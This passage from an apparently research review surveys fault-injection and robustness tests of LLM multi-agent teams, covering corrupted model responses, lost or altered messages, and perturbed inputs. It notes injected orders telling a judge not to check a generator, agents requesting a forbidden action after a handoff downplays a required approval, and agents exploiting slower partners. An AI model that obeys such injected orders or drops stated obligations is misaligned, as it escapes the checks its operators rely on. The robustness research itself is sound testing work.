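An experiment could separate these explanations by giving both judges the same recorded answers, half of them correct and half with planted errors, with and without the order to trust the generator. If obedience is the cause, GPT-5 should catch most of the errors without the order and almost none with it, while DeepSeek-V3 should change much less. If GPT-5 misses the errors even without the order, obedience is not the problem. If DeepSeek-V3 rejects correct answers about as often as wrong ones, its high score reflects a general tendency to reject answers rather than an ability to spot errors. The errors should come from a model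 unrelated to either judge. Testing more than two models and varying the wording from "the generator is usually right" to "never check" would also help.

Jia and colleagues recommend that agents pause or raise a flag when instructions contradict each other or the evidence. This would help with conflicting requirements, but it is less clear that it would help with blind trust, where the instructions don't contradict each other and the judge has to look for evidence against an answer it was told not to check. Choosing a less obedient model is not much of a remedy either, since it may also ignore sound instructions.

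### Four tiers of fault tolerance

To describe how teams recovered, four of the researchers read the run records and listed the behaviors they saw, and GPT-5 then labelled the remaining records. They sorted the behaviors into four tiers according to what makes recovery possible:

- **Mechanism:** the structure of the system, such as a critique loop, a vote, an automatic retry or a second path for the same information.
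- **Rule:** fixed program logic, such as code that discards duplicate messages.
- **Prompt:** instructions that define roles and tell agents what to do in unusual cases.
- **Reasoning:** the model's own ability to notice that something is wrong and work out what the user intended.

The forum team from the first section could have all four. A loop back to the worker would be a mechanism, and a program that rejects undated evidence would be a rule. The verifier's prompt could require it to confirm the year, and the decision agent could notice by itself that a post with 900 votes might be the top post of all time.

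The tiers help identify why a recovery failed. In some runs, an agent correctly recognized that its instructions conflicted but lacked a mechanism for asking the user. In others, an agent kept to its proper role despite an injected order but did not recognize that the information it received was false. Rewriting the prompt would not solve either problem.

In the tests, mechanisms handled most faulty tool calls, and rules handled abnormal message traffic and overlong histories in MetaGPT. Neither caught false statements, contradictions or vague tasks, because these are well-formed text, so the main defence against them was the model's reasoning.

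The tiers' detection rates are less convincing, because they show only that a tier was involved, not that an agent noticed the fault. Jia and colleagues report a rate of 100% for the prompt tier under both configuration faults, on the grounds that these faults edit the prompt and so always involve it. That includes the blind-trust runs in MetaGPT and Camel, none of which succeeded. The reasoning tier also has a rate of 100% for false statements, although most of those runs failed in MetaGPT.

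The tiers are also harder to separate in practice than by definition. Mechanisms are supposed to work independently of an agent's reasoning, but a review stage built into the software can catch only what the reviewing model notices. MetaGPT's mechanisms responded to false statements in 42.2% of runs with GPT-5 and 5.5% with DeepSeek-V3.

### Why MAS-FIRE cannot rank the designs

Each system in MAS-FIRE ran on its own benchmark, so the results do not show whether a difference between systems comes from the team's design or its task. MetaGPT wrote programs, in which one wrong step can fail every test. Table-Critic answered questions about a table that presumably remained available to check against. Table-Critic's advantage with bad plans may come from its correction loop or from access to the table. It may also reflect a different kind of fault, since planning a software project is unlike planning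 how to read a table. Running both designs on both sets of tasks would show which of these matters.

Running each task only once per condition is a particular problem for Camel, which solved barely a third of its tasks even with no fault injected. The published scores for role ambiguity match 58 successes out of 95 with GPT-5 (61.1%) and 58 out of 83 with DeepSeek-V3 (69.9%). On these figures, Camel solved the same number of tasks with both models under the fault, and DeepSeek-V3 looks more robust only because it had solved fewer in the clean run. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of either loss the fault caused.

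Some comparisons between the models are also uncertain. GPT-5 has a 12-point advantage with inexecutable plans in MetaGPT, but a simple calculation gives a range of 1 to 23 points. Its 22-point advantage with false statements is clearly above zero. Using GPT-5 as the labeller affects only the figures for the tiers, because the benchmarks determine whether a task succeeded.

### Damaging the responses of the backbone model

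Most agents reach their backbone model over the internet through a provider's application programming interface (API), using client software that handles each request and response. IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* modifies that software while the agents run, so that it changes the model's responses before the agents read them, without changing the agents' own code. The software-engineering conference ASE accepted the AgentChaos paper for 2026, and the figures given here come from the developers' project pages.

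The tool has six basic faults, which follow the classical division into crashes, omissions and wrong values:

- **Crashes:** a server error or a timeout.
- **Omissions:** an empty response, or one cut off at 30% of its length.
- **Wrong values:** garbled characters, or a response in the wrong format.

Each of the six faults can affect either the text of a response or the tool call in it. It can occur once, at every call, at each call with a probability of 0.3, or at the first three calls, which gives 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations. Nine more configurations place a fault at a chosen point in the run, and eight simulate compound incidents, such as a delay followed by an error, for a total of 65.

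The schedules do not expose every system to the same number of faults. If each call has a 0.3 probability of a fault, a pipeline of five agents that each call the model once will have at least one fault in $1 - 0.7^5 = 83\%$ of runs. A two-agent team that makes two calls will have one in 51%. IntelligentDDS excludes runs in which no fault occurred, which removes part of this difference, but longer runs still have more faults. The exclusion can also bias the results, because a fault in a late call can only affect runs that last long enough, and those are probably runs on harder tasks. A fair comparison would use the fault-free results for exactly the same tasks.

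### Which design lost the most

The developers rebuilt five systems on Google's Agent Development Kit, a common software framework. MapCoder is a pipeline of five agents that plan, write and debug a program. MAD is the debate system that Huang and colleagues also tested. AutoGen is a conversation between two agents, and EvoMAC is a four-agent team that improves its work over several rounds. These four all ran on the same six benchmarks, which avoids the main weakness of MAS-FIRE. The fifth, Mini-SE, is a single agent that repairs software.

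The table gives the average loss over the fault configurations on HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems, in percentage points:

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (repeated improvement) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

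MapCoder lost about twice as much as any other system with every backbone model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it also lost the most on the other five benchmarks (34 to 49 points), including general knowledge questions and mathematics. This agrees with MetaGPT's poor results and with the results for linear teams in Huang and colleagues' study. In a pipeline, later agents have little opportunity to ask again for input that arrived damaged.

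The AgentChaos project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, states that the robustness ranking is identical across all four backbones, but its own figures contradict this. MapCoder lost the most with every model, but the order of the other systems changed. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the second most with each of the other models. MAD lost the least with GPT-5.2 and Seed-1.8, and AutoGen with DeepSeek-V3.2. Among these three systems, the best and worst differ by only 1.4 to 5.7 points. Averaging over many faults does not remove all the noise from this comparison, because every loss for a given system and model is measured from the same fault-free success rate. If that rate were three points too high by chance, every loss would be too.

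The developers also conclude that robustness is determined by architecture rather than model capability. Their results suggest that architecture matters more for this kind of damage, since changing the backbone moved a system's average loss by at most 6.5 points. But they tested only one pipeline, and its particular prompts and tools could also have affected its robustness. The basic faults also mainly cut short, remove or corrupt a response, which software can often detect without understanding the text. In MAS-FIRE, where many faults changed the meaning but not the form, changing the backbone moved one robustness score by 64 points.

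Mini-SE lost only 0.87 points on SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark. This is hard to reconcile with the developers' claim that every system degrades significantly. It is also weak evidence that single agents are robust, because a system cannot lose more points than its clean success rate, and the other four systems did not run on that benchmark.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested combinations of model and agent software more systematically, in 1,350 runs. It ran three agent frameworks, each with a smaller and a larger gpt-oss model, on the same 25 tasks under three fault conditions, three times each. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. The paper also reports some evidence, which it calls only suggestive, that a framework's error handling matters more than model size. The faults imitated problems with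 the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, in proportions taken from 57,240 discussion threads in public software projects. AgentChaos instead weights every configuration equally in its averages, so they do not estimate the loss an operator should expect in practice.

### Truncation, crashes and repeated faults

In AgentChaos, truncated text caused the largest losses. Server errors and timeouts look more serious but did less harm, because agents usually noticed them and tried again. A truncated plan can still read like a plan, so the next agent works from whatever it contains. Garbled characters lowered scores by less than 7 points, the least of any text fault, so the results do not support the AgentChaos documentation's description of wrong values as the most dangerous category.

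The comparison with crashes is complicated by how the crash is injected. In the documentation's sample record, the agent receives a sentence about a server error as the content of an otherwise ordinary response. A real server error arrives as a status code, and many client programs retry the call before an agent sees anything. A crash injected this way tests whether agents understand an error message more than whether the software around them can recover.

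Agents do not always respond well to visible errors, either. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters a temporary tool error that a retry would have cleared. Five of the six retried the call in at most 37% of cases.

*AgentCheck* (2026) altered the tool responses given to single agents and found a similar contrast between visible and hidden faults. Across five combinations of model and agent design, the agents passed 184 of 200 tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 95 of 200 in which it returned poor data. The models differed widely on poor data, from 13 passes out of 40 for Llama to 29 for DeepSeek.

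Faults at every model call lowered MapCoder's score by up to 62.4 points and, according to the developers, largely erased the differences between the designs. This is unsurprising, since no arrangement of agents can do much when every model response is damaged. A backup provider might help, but adding one would change the system being tested.

A single early fault lowered a pipeline's score by up to 83.9 points, more than the largest drop when faults occurred at every call. This is probably because the figure for repeated faults is an average over several fault types, including the nearly harmless garbled characters, while the figure for early faults comes from one especially damaging case. Compound faults lowered MapCoder's score by up to 86.4 points, so it must have solved at least 86.4% of those tasks without faults and at most 13.6% with them.

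### Finding the fault afterwards

AgentChaos also tests whether existing methods can identify the injected fault from the record of a run. These methods named the right fault type in less than 53% of cases and the right step in less than 56%. Rule-based methods did slightly better on the type (about 52%) than language models did (at most 47%).

The methods correctly identified truncation, the most harmful fault, only 4.3% of the time. Guessing among the six types would be right about 17% of the time, so the methods must have systematically mistaken truncation for something else. The developers report that people similarly mistake truncation for a lack of ability in the model. An engineer who does so may pay for a better model when the problem is a limit on response length.

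A clean run of the same task should make diagnosis easier, because it shows what the damaged response ought to have looked like. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides faulty and fault-free runs matched by input in AgentChaosBench, an unrelated project despite its name. Its 275 runs cover five agent systems, with ten types of fault and a fault-free control.

When a response reaches the provider's length limit, the API normally labels it as cut off for that reason, so a program can detect the truncation by checking the label before any agent reads the text. A dropped connection may leave no such label, so the program would also have to check that the response is complete, for instance by requiring a fixed closing line.

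## Experiments that lose or damage messages between agents

Faults can also occur in the messages between agents that are all working correctly. Zhou and colleagues damaged only these messages and did not change the agents, tools or backbone models.

Their 100 tasks come from five domains: a simulated online shop, an administration site, a copy of Reddit, software repair from the SWE-bench benchmark, and office work from the TheAgentCompany benchmark. The researchers built three workflows with AutoGen, a software framework for agents that exchange messages. "Sequential" is the chain from the forum example, "Flat" is the same chain with a direct branch from the worker to the decision agent, and "Hierarchical" is a supervisor with one worker. Each workflow ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. The study includes over 29,000 runs, 18,900 of them in the main comparison.

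### Three stages and six faults

Each fault occurs at one of three stages. In the forum example, the request is the planner's instruction to the worker, the observation is the page that the forum returns, and the evidence handoff is the worker's message to the verifier with the books, scores and dates. Zhou and colleagues did not inject faults into the message that starts the task, because losing it could keep the agents from ever starting to work together.

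The main comparison uses six faults. One removes the request. In the other five, the handoff never arrives, misses its deadline, is outdated, is readable but incomplete, or has altered content.

### From a network disturbance to a failed task

The study follows a fault through four steps, though one step doesn't necessarily lead to the next. For example, a network connection slows down (the source), so the verifier receives nothing before its deadline (the symptom). The verifier then reports to the decision agent without any evidence (the consequence), and the user gets an unsupported answer (the outcome).

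To examine the first step, the researchers disturbed the network in 3,600 runs. In 36.0% of them, the agents experienced none of the symptoms the study tracked. A fixed delay caused a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%. Packet loss, reset connections and temporary splits in the network also caused timeouts, so a timeout alone does not reveal its cause. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted content, presumably because the network's own checks caught the damage. Testers who only disturb the network will therefore learn little about how a team handles wrong content. To test that, they have to alter the messages themselves.

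Late messages can also change how agents treat each other. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. As delays grew, agents began to exploit slower partners without being told to, but cooperation recovered when delays became very long.

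In the main comparison, 15,882 faults reached their target. Of these, 89.4% had a recorded effect on the team's later state or behavior, and 80.2% ended in task failure. The failure rate varied only moderately by symptom, from 73.4% for timeouts to 85.5% for incomplete messages. In 1,457 runs, the fault had a recorded effect but the team still succeeded.

The 80.2% figure includes tasks that the teams also failed without a fault, and it averages over three workflows with very different results, so it is not a general failure rate for damaged messages. Flat succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, Sequential in 3.3% and Hierarchical in 3.2%. The clean-conditional loss was 96.5% to 97.2% for Sequential and Hierarchical, depending on the model, and 36.8% to 61.6% for Flat.

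### Incomplete messages and silent failures

Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, about two thirds of the total, 20.7% were silent. The share varies greatly with the fault:

| Fault | Silent share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Handoff readable but incomplete | 76.2% |
| Handoff altered | 26.3% |
| Handoff outdated | 10.0% |
| Request never arrives | 2.3% |
| Handoff never arrives | 0% |
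| Handoff misses its deadline | 0% |

Software waiting for a handoff can detect that it hasn't arrived. If an incomplete handoff arrives, the wait ends, and the receiver can detect the gap only if it has information about what the message should contain. Altered content may be easier to detect than missing content because it can contradict something else the receiver has read, such as the wording of the task.

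Incomplete handoffs caused 69.6% of all silent failures, so a program that checks for required fields would be a sensible first defence. It would still miss a message that includes a fact but drops the obligation that follows from it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes such a case, in which a reviewing agent reports that an approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent requests the forbidden action.

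Content can also go missing without any fault. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared one agent that kept its whole history over eight rounds with a chain of eight agents, each of which inherited only a 300-character note. Depending on the model, the chain lost 19% to 48% of the benefit of that history. Agents that inherited the complete record did as well as the single agent, so the loss came from the summary, not the change of agent.

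### Why the worst fault depends on the task

The failure rates for altered and incomplete handoffs differ sharply between domains, even within the Flat workflow:

| Domain | Failures with altered handoff | Failures with incomplete handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Reddit | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| TheAgentCompany | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| SWE-bench | 3.1% | 100.0% |

(The administration tasks were less sensitive to both faults.)

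Zhou and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the tasks use evidence. In Shopping, the worker may have already completed the user's request in the shop before it sends the handoff. Altered evidence then causes correct work to fail final acceptance. The other three domains in the table require explicit evidence with the answer, and an incomplete handoff can leave that evidence out.

This explains the damage from missing content better than it explains why altered content was harmless in SWE-bench. The check there may be stricter about whether the required evidence is present than about whether it is correct.

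An incomplete handoff also did more harm than no handoff. On SWE-bench under Flat, no run with an incomplete handoff succeeded. When the handoff never arrived, 78.9% to 100% of the runs with a successful clean counterpart still succeeded, depending on the model. In both cases, the decision agent received an intact copy of the evidence through the direct branch. It may have preferred the incomplete version because the verifier had approved it, or the scoring may have counted any run in which the verifier accepted incomplete evidence as a failure. The difference matters to operators because users would get worse answers only if the first explanation is right.

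### What the team can still find out

The stage of a fault matters because it determines whether the team can obtain the lost information again. The administration tasks show this most clearly. The table gives the share of clean successes that survived when a message never arrived, in the order DeepSeek / Qwen3.5-9B / Qwen3.8-27B:

| Workflow | Request lost (%) | Observation lost (%) | Handoff lost (%) |
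|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7 / 72.4 / 56.2 | 72.2 / 75.9 / 35.4 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Hierarchical | 94.6 / 75.0 / 55.1 | 62.5 / 75.0 / 34.7 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Flat | 87.0 / 75.0 / 55.1 | 75.9 / 78.6 / 34.7 | 94.4 / 96.4 / 100.0 |

In these tasks, the worker looks things up in a loop, so a later page may contain the information from a lost one. Of 110 DeepSeek runs in Sequential and Hierarchical that lost an observation, the worker later received another table in 82, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 all failed. The handoff comes after the loop ends, and none of the 110 matching runs with a lost handoff contains another tool call.

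In the Reddit, SWE-bench and TheAgentCompany workflows, every run that lost its request or an observation failed. The researchers searched the records for a later step that collected the evidence again and found none.

### The value of a second path

Flat's advantage over Sequential comes almost entirely from runs in which the fault affected the handoff. When the handoff never arrived, switching from Sequential to Flat raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points, fixing 584 failed runs without causing any new failures. When the handoff was altered, the gain was 42.3 points. When the fault affected the request or the observation, the difference was at most 0.7 points, because the direct branch begins only after the worker has gathered the evidence, so a lost request leaves both paths with nothing to carry.

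With the second path, runs failed obviously much less often, but they failed silently, with a bad result that looked normal, almost as often. Among matched runs with complete detection records, 94.6% failed in Sequential and 32.1% in Flat, but the share of runs that failed silently fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%. Silent failures therefore made up over half of the failures in Flat.

### How much of the advantage follows from the test

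The direct branch carries a copy of the evidence made before the injector acts, and none of the faults in the main comparison affected that copy. The experiment therefore measures how much an intact second path helps, but not how often a second path would stay intact. In the study's trial of protection methods, Flat succeeded in none of 18 runs when the same fault reached every evidence path. In a real system, two paths may share a network connection, and they certainly share the worker, so if the worker misreads the date of a forum post, both paths carry the wrong date.

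The definition of success also favours Flat, because a correct answer may count only if the expected evidence supports it. A chain that loses its only evidence message can hardly meet this requirement, even if it answers "Book B". The gap in correct answers is probably smaller than the gap between 53.0% and 3.3%. Scoring the same runs on their answers alone would measure it.

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, separated the direct effect of a fault from the agents' response to it. They flipped some of the moves in a game where players gain most by cooperating. Each flip changed both the move that other agents saw and the move that counted in the game. Honest agents cooperated less as the corruption increased, but most of the drop in success came directly from the flipped moves. Losing the only copy of the evidence in a chain of agents also does direct harm,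 so it is a poor test of how well the agents reason.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of faults. Five of the six faults in the main comparison occur at the handoff, the only stage where the direct branch helps, so an overall gap of about 50 points implies an average gain of roughly 60 points at the handoff. If the faults had been divided evenly among the three stages, the overall gap would have been only about 20 points.

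Operators also need to know how often each fault occurs, which an injection study cannot show. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that 2.6% of the issues it examined concerned communication, including messages that never reached another component and a network failure between agents. That figure covers only problems that somebody noticed and reported, so it would seldom include an incomplete message that was accepted as complete.

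### Changing the workflow or the model

Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the workflow with changing the model. For this they used a different mix of faults and 1,408 faulted cases with known outcomes for all nine combinations of workflow and model. Switching to the Flat workflow recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching the model recovered 0.2% to 4.5%. The two changes recovered almost entirely different cases.

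The choice of model still mattered, especially where the evidence remained available. In Flat, the clean-conditional loss differed by 25 points between the best and worst models. A model cannot restore evidence that never reached it, and outside the administration tasks these workflows gave it little opportunity to ask again. Larger models were not always better. After a lost observation in the administration tasks, Qwen3.5-9B kept at least 75% of its successes, while Qwen3.8-27B kept only about 35%. The models may also have run on different providers' servers, so these differences may not be due to model ability alone.

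### Why studies disagree about the best topology

Huang and colleagues found that hierarchical teams were the most resilient, while Zhou and colleagues' Hierarchical workflow did no better than a chain. But the label "hierarchical" covers both a judge that compares two answers to the same question and a supervisor that receives messages from a single worker. Adding workers would not necessarily help. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the branches of an agent tree work on different subtasks, so one branch cannot replace another.

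In both studies, the more resilient design may do better because it gives the deciding agent an alternative to the damaged information. The judge has the second debater's answer, and Flat's decision agent has a second copy of the evidence. This is an inference from comparing the two studies, and neither tested it. The two alternatives also protect against different failures. A second copy helps if a connection fails, but it repeats any mistake the worker made. A second debater can also correct the other debater's mistake, provided it does not make the same one.

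Three other studies can serve as a check. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced the answers of some agents in teams of five with stereotyped ones. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made one of six GPT-3.5 agents give a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues tracked how far a codeword spread, which doesn't measure whether the team's task succeeds.

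| Study | Least affected | Most affected | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | debate with a judge, AgentVerse | chains | loss of task score |
| Zhou and colleagues | chain with a bypass | chain, supervisor with one worker | task success |
| Chataigner and colleagues | fully connected group, mesh | chain, cycle | changed decisions |
| Shen and colleagues | chain | fully connected group | correct answers that became wrong |
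| Xie and colleagues | chain with cross-links (82%), chain (92%) | star (100%), fully connected group (98%) | share of agents with the codeword |

Chataigner and colleagues' results mostly fit the inference. Their agents predicted people's income, reoffending or readmission to hospital from short records, and the injected answers were always "yes" for men and "no" for women. In a star network, the central agent answers first, four outer agents respond, and the central agent then decides. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the answers of up to three outer agents hardly changed the final decision, because at least one unaltered answer remained. Replacing all four changed about 13.5% of decisions. Replacing the central agent's first answer, which every outer agent reads, changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the central agent's own.

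In that study's chain, replacing the fourth agent's answer changed 30% of the fifth agent's decisions with Gemma-4-26B-A4B, even though every agent had the full record of the person as well as the previous agent's answer. Intact evidence was therefore not enough to protect the decision. Other agents' independent conclusions may protect better than raw evidence, or the majority vote in the fully connected group may account for much of the protection there.

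Shen and colleagues found the opposite ranking. When they removed links from a fully connected group until only a chain was left, their measure of how often one agent's error spoiled the team's answer fell by up to 19%. The measure gives less weight to agents with many links, so the unweighted difference was presumably larger.

The order in which agents answer may explain the conflict. In Chataigner and colleagues' fully connected group, all five agents answered independently before reading each other's answers. Shen and colleagues' agents answered one after another, and each read the earlier answers first. An error could then influence later agents directly before they had produced their own answers, so the extra links increased exposure to the error without adding independent answers. The models also differed in age and ability between the two studies, which could explain some of the conflict.

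Researchers could test the inference directly by keeping the chain and varying only what the decision agent receives besides the verifier's message. It would receive either nothing else, a copy of the worker's evidence, or the findings of a second worker that searched separately. Researchers would damage the handoff in some runs and mislead the first worker in others. If the inference is correct, the copy should help only when the handoff is damaged, while the second worker should help in both cases.

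## Tests with perturbed inputs and changed conditions

A team of agents can also fail because conditions have changed, even when every component works and every message arrives intact. In the forum example, a user might ask for "the book in the top-scoring post since January" instead of the one in this year's highest-rated post. This is a perturbed input, because the wording is new but the correct answer is still Book B. If the developers use the same team to compare prices in an online shop, it faces a distribution shift, meaning that its tasks differ in kind or difficulty from those it was built for. The system can also change while the tasks stay the same, for instance when a provider replaces the backbone model with a new version.

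When testers reword a task or change the system, they can compare the new run with the original, so the paired scores used for injected faults still work. Tests in a new domain have no matching original run. If the team solves fewer shopping tasks than forum tasks, the shopping tasks may just be harder.

### Rewording and tool faults in one test

ReliabilityBench, which Gupta published in January 2026, combines repeated runs ($k$), reworded tasks ($\varepsilon$) and tool faults ($\lambda$) in the surface $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$. The rewording relies on an action metamorphic relation, a rule that two task descriptions with the same meaning should lead to the same final state, whatever steps the agent takes. For example, "tomorrow" and tomorrow's date should produce the same booking. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the test swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the task's conditions.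 At 0.2, it also adds irrelevant information, paraphrases and corrections partway through.

The agents attempted 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. They ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both old models by now, in two designs. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls. A Reflexion agent does the same but also reviews its failures and revises its approach. Each combination ran twice at three strengths of rewording, with and without tool faults, for 480 runs per model. These are the results for Gemini, with successes out of 80 calculated from the published percentages:

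| Design | Original wording | Strongest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 97.5% (78) | 90.0% (72) |
| Reflexion | 96.3% (77) | 86.3% (69) |

GPT-4o fell by a similar amount, from 95.0% to 88.8% for both designs together, and cost 82 times as much to run.

Gupta's evidence that simpler agents cope better under stress is weak. The designs differ by only three runs out of 80 at the strongest rewording, and those runs cover 20 tasks.

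The reported effects of tool faults are doubtful. The published drops are 7.5 points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion, exactly the same as the drops from rewording. But in a separate set of 80 runs with mixed faults of the same strength, the agents succeeded 96.25% of the time, so the real effect may be much smaller. Gupta reports a success rate of 84.0% for rewording and faults together, which does not match any whole number of successes in 80 runs or in 40 pairs of runs. The experiment therefore can't show whether rewording and faults do more damage together than separately, which is the main thing a combined surface could add.

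The method applies to teams more easily than the numbers do, because a check of the final state works for any number of agents. In the forum team, only the planner reads the user's own words. It may turn an awkward request into a clear one, or misread it and mislead every agent after it. A team's extra tool calls also expose it to more faults.

### Perturbed inputs with recent models

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, again of single agents, on ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves work across several software applications. The researchers altered one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work or the descriptions of the tools. They altered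 each input in three ways, by removing something, adding something irrelevant or making something incorrect, which gives 12 kinds of perturbation.

When essential information was missing, a simulated user supplied it if the agent asked. This is a fairer test than the vague instructions in MAS-FIRE, where asking could not improve the score.

Every model did worse on both benchmarks, with an average loss of 21.8% of the clean score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. A good clean score did not guarantee a small loss. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean APEX-Agents tasks, but Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5% of its score and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1%. The figures for individual models are uncertain because each clean score comes from one attempt at 25 tasks. For example, Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss on APEX-Agents, falling from 40.0 to 39.0, but two more full successes in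 the clean runs would have raised its clean score to 48 and its loss to 19%.

The researchers also read the records of all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after passing the clean one. In 27 of them, the agent never expressed any doubt about a value or an answer. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. In a team, the next agent would receive this value with no warning attached. (The audit covers only failures, so it cannot show how often doubt saved a run.)

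### When the better team loses more

In an invented example, a single agent solves 70 of 100 tasks with clean inputs and 56 with noisy ones, while a team solves 80 and 60.

| | Clean | Noisy | Points lost | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 70 | 56 | 14 | 20% |
| Team | 80 | 60 | 20 | 25% |

The team still performs better than the single agent with noisy inputs, but it is less robust. An operator who expects this amount of noise should choose the team if the four extra successes justify its cost. If worse noise doubled both losses, however, the single agent would solve 42 tasks and the team 40. A report should give both the scores and the percentage losses, because the scores alone don't make clear how fast the team's advantage shrinks, and the losses alone wrongly suggest that the single agent is the better choice at the tested noise level.

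In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with real models. They tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics questions. In each team, one model answered the question several times, and the most common answer became the team's answer. The noise was either random punctuation or misspellings, including real ones from Wikipedia.

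The Wikipedia misspellings lowered the average accuracy of a single agent from 68.8% to 60.6%, and that of a ten-agent vote from 78.9% to 70.2%. Voting raised accuracy by about ten points with or without the misspellings, so the loss they caused was almost the same for one agent (8.2 points) as for ten (8.7 points). Ten agents voting on misspelled questions were slightly more accurate than one agent answering clean questions.

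Alavi and colleagues suggest that noise pushes a model into the same mistake each time, so the votes agree on a wrong answer. This fits the limits on voting with correlated errors. Some of the misspelled questions are also hard for anyone to understand. In one, a woman who sells her ducks' eggs "bakes muffins por heir friends every days Width four". The model did not subtract the four eggs used for baking and answered $26 instead of $18. Each misspelling is authentic, but few people would make so many in one question.

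With the heaviest punctuation noise, the average loss was 3.6 points for one agent and 4.2 for ten. These averages don't support the paper's claim that five to ten agents largely neutralize such noise.

### Debates over unreliable information

The agents in that vote never read each other's answers. Agents that discuss their answers face another problem, which is how far to trust the information they are given. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), agents debated under a judge after receiving a correct or misleading text. With GPT-4o and a misleading text, accuracy fell from 57.3% after one round to 45.3% after five. Longer debates also made the agents more willing to accept correct texts, so the extra rounds seem to have increased trust in the text whether or not it was correct. If so, the right number of rounds depends on how often the team's sources are wrong.

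Debate can also lower accuracy when the agents differ in ability. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that this sometimes happened even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Models often abandoned correct answers after reading another agent's reasoning, and tended to agree instead of challenging its flaws.

*AgentFugue* (2026) reports the opposite for teams that search for information and share their findings through a common hub. The weaker models gained the most, and even the strongest, Kimi, gained a few points compared with working alone. The results may conflict because a new piece of evidence helps a strong model more than a weaker model's opinion does, but this is a guess, since the studies also used different tasks and models.

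### New domains and harder tasks

Evidence on distribution shift is thin. None of the team studies in this section moves an unchanged team to a truly unfamiliar domain and measures how much its performance drops. *EH-Benchmark Ophthalmic Hallucination Benchmark and Agent-Driven Top-Down Traceable Reasoning Workflow* (2025) tested a medical team on 1,250 questions after replacing words with synonyms and shuffling the answer options, and the team's consistency fell by only 0.54%. The paper calls this test "out-of-distribution", but it measured robustness to rewording and reordering.

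Some evidence suggests that robustness in one domain does little to predict robustness in another. In *AgentPerturb*, the ten models' rankings on one benchmark were almost unrelated to their rankings on the other. Incorrect procedures did slightly more damage than any other perturbation on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's request did by far the most damage on Toolathlon. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that the most harmful message fault differed between online shopping and software repair.

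A proper test would need a reference for how hard the new tasks are. One option is to run both the team and a single agent with the same backbone model on the old and new tasks. If both lose 20 points, the new tasks are probably just harder. If the single agent loses 20 points and the team loses 35, the team's roles and prompts probably do not suit the new domain. The developers should not adjust either system to the new tasks before the test, because that would remove the shift the test is meant to measure.

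### A new model or an altered tool

Replacing one agent's model with a better one can temporarily make a team perform worse. *TeamTR* (2026) trained three agents together for 20 stages, using Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, and then replaced the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, with the newer and larger Qwen3-8B. Performance on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately dropped by 18% and recovered only gradually with more training. First aligning the new agent using 500 sample contexts avoided most of the drop. These agents had learned to work with each other, so a team that relies only on prompts may react less strongly.

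An upgrade can also improve robustness on one benchmark but not on another. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2's performance fell less than that of its predecessor, GLM-5.1, on APEX-Agents (27.4% against 40.5%) but more on Toolathlon (55.6% against 22.1%). The Toolathlon result is especially noisy because the two models solved only four and six of the 25 clean tasks.

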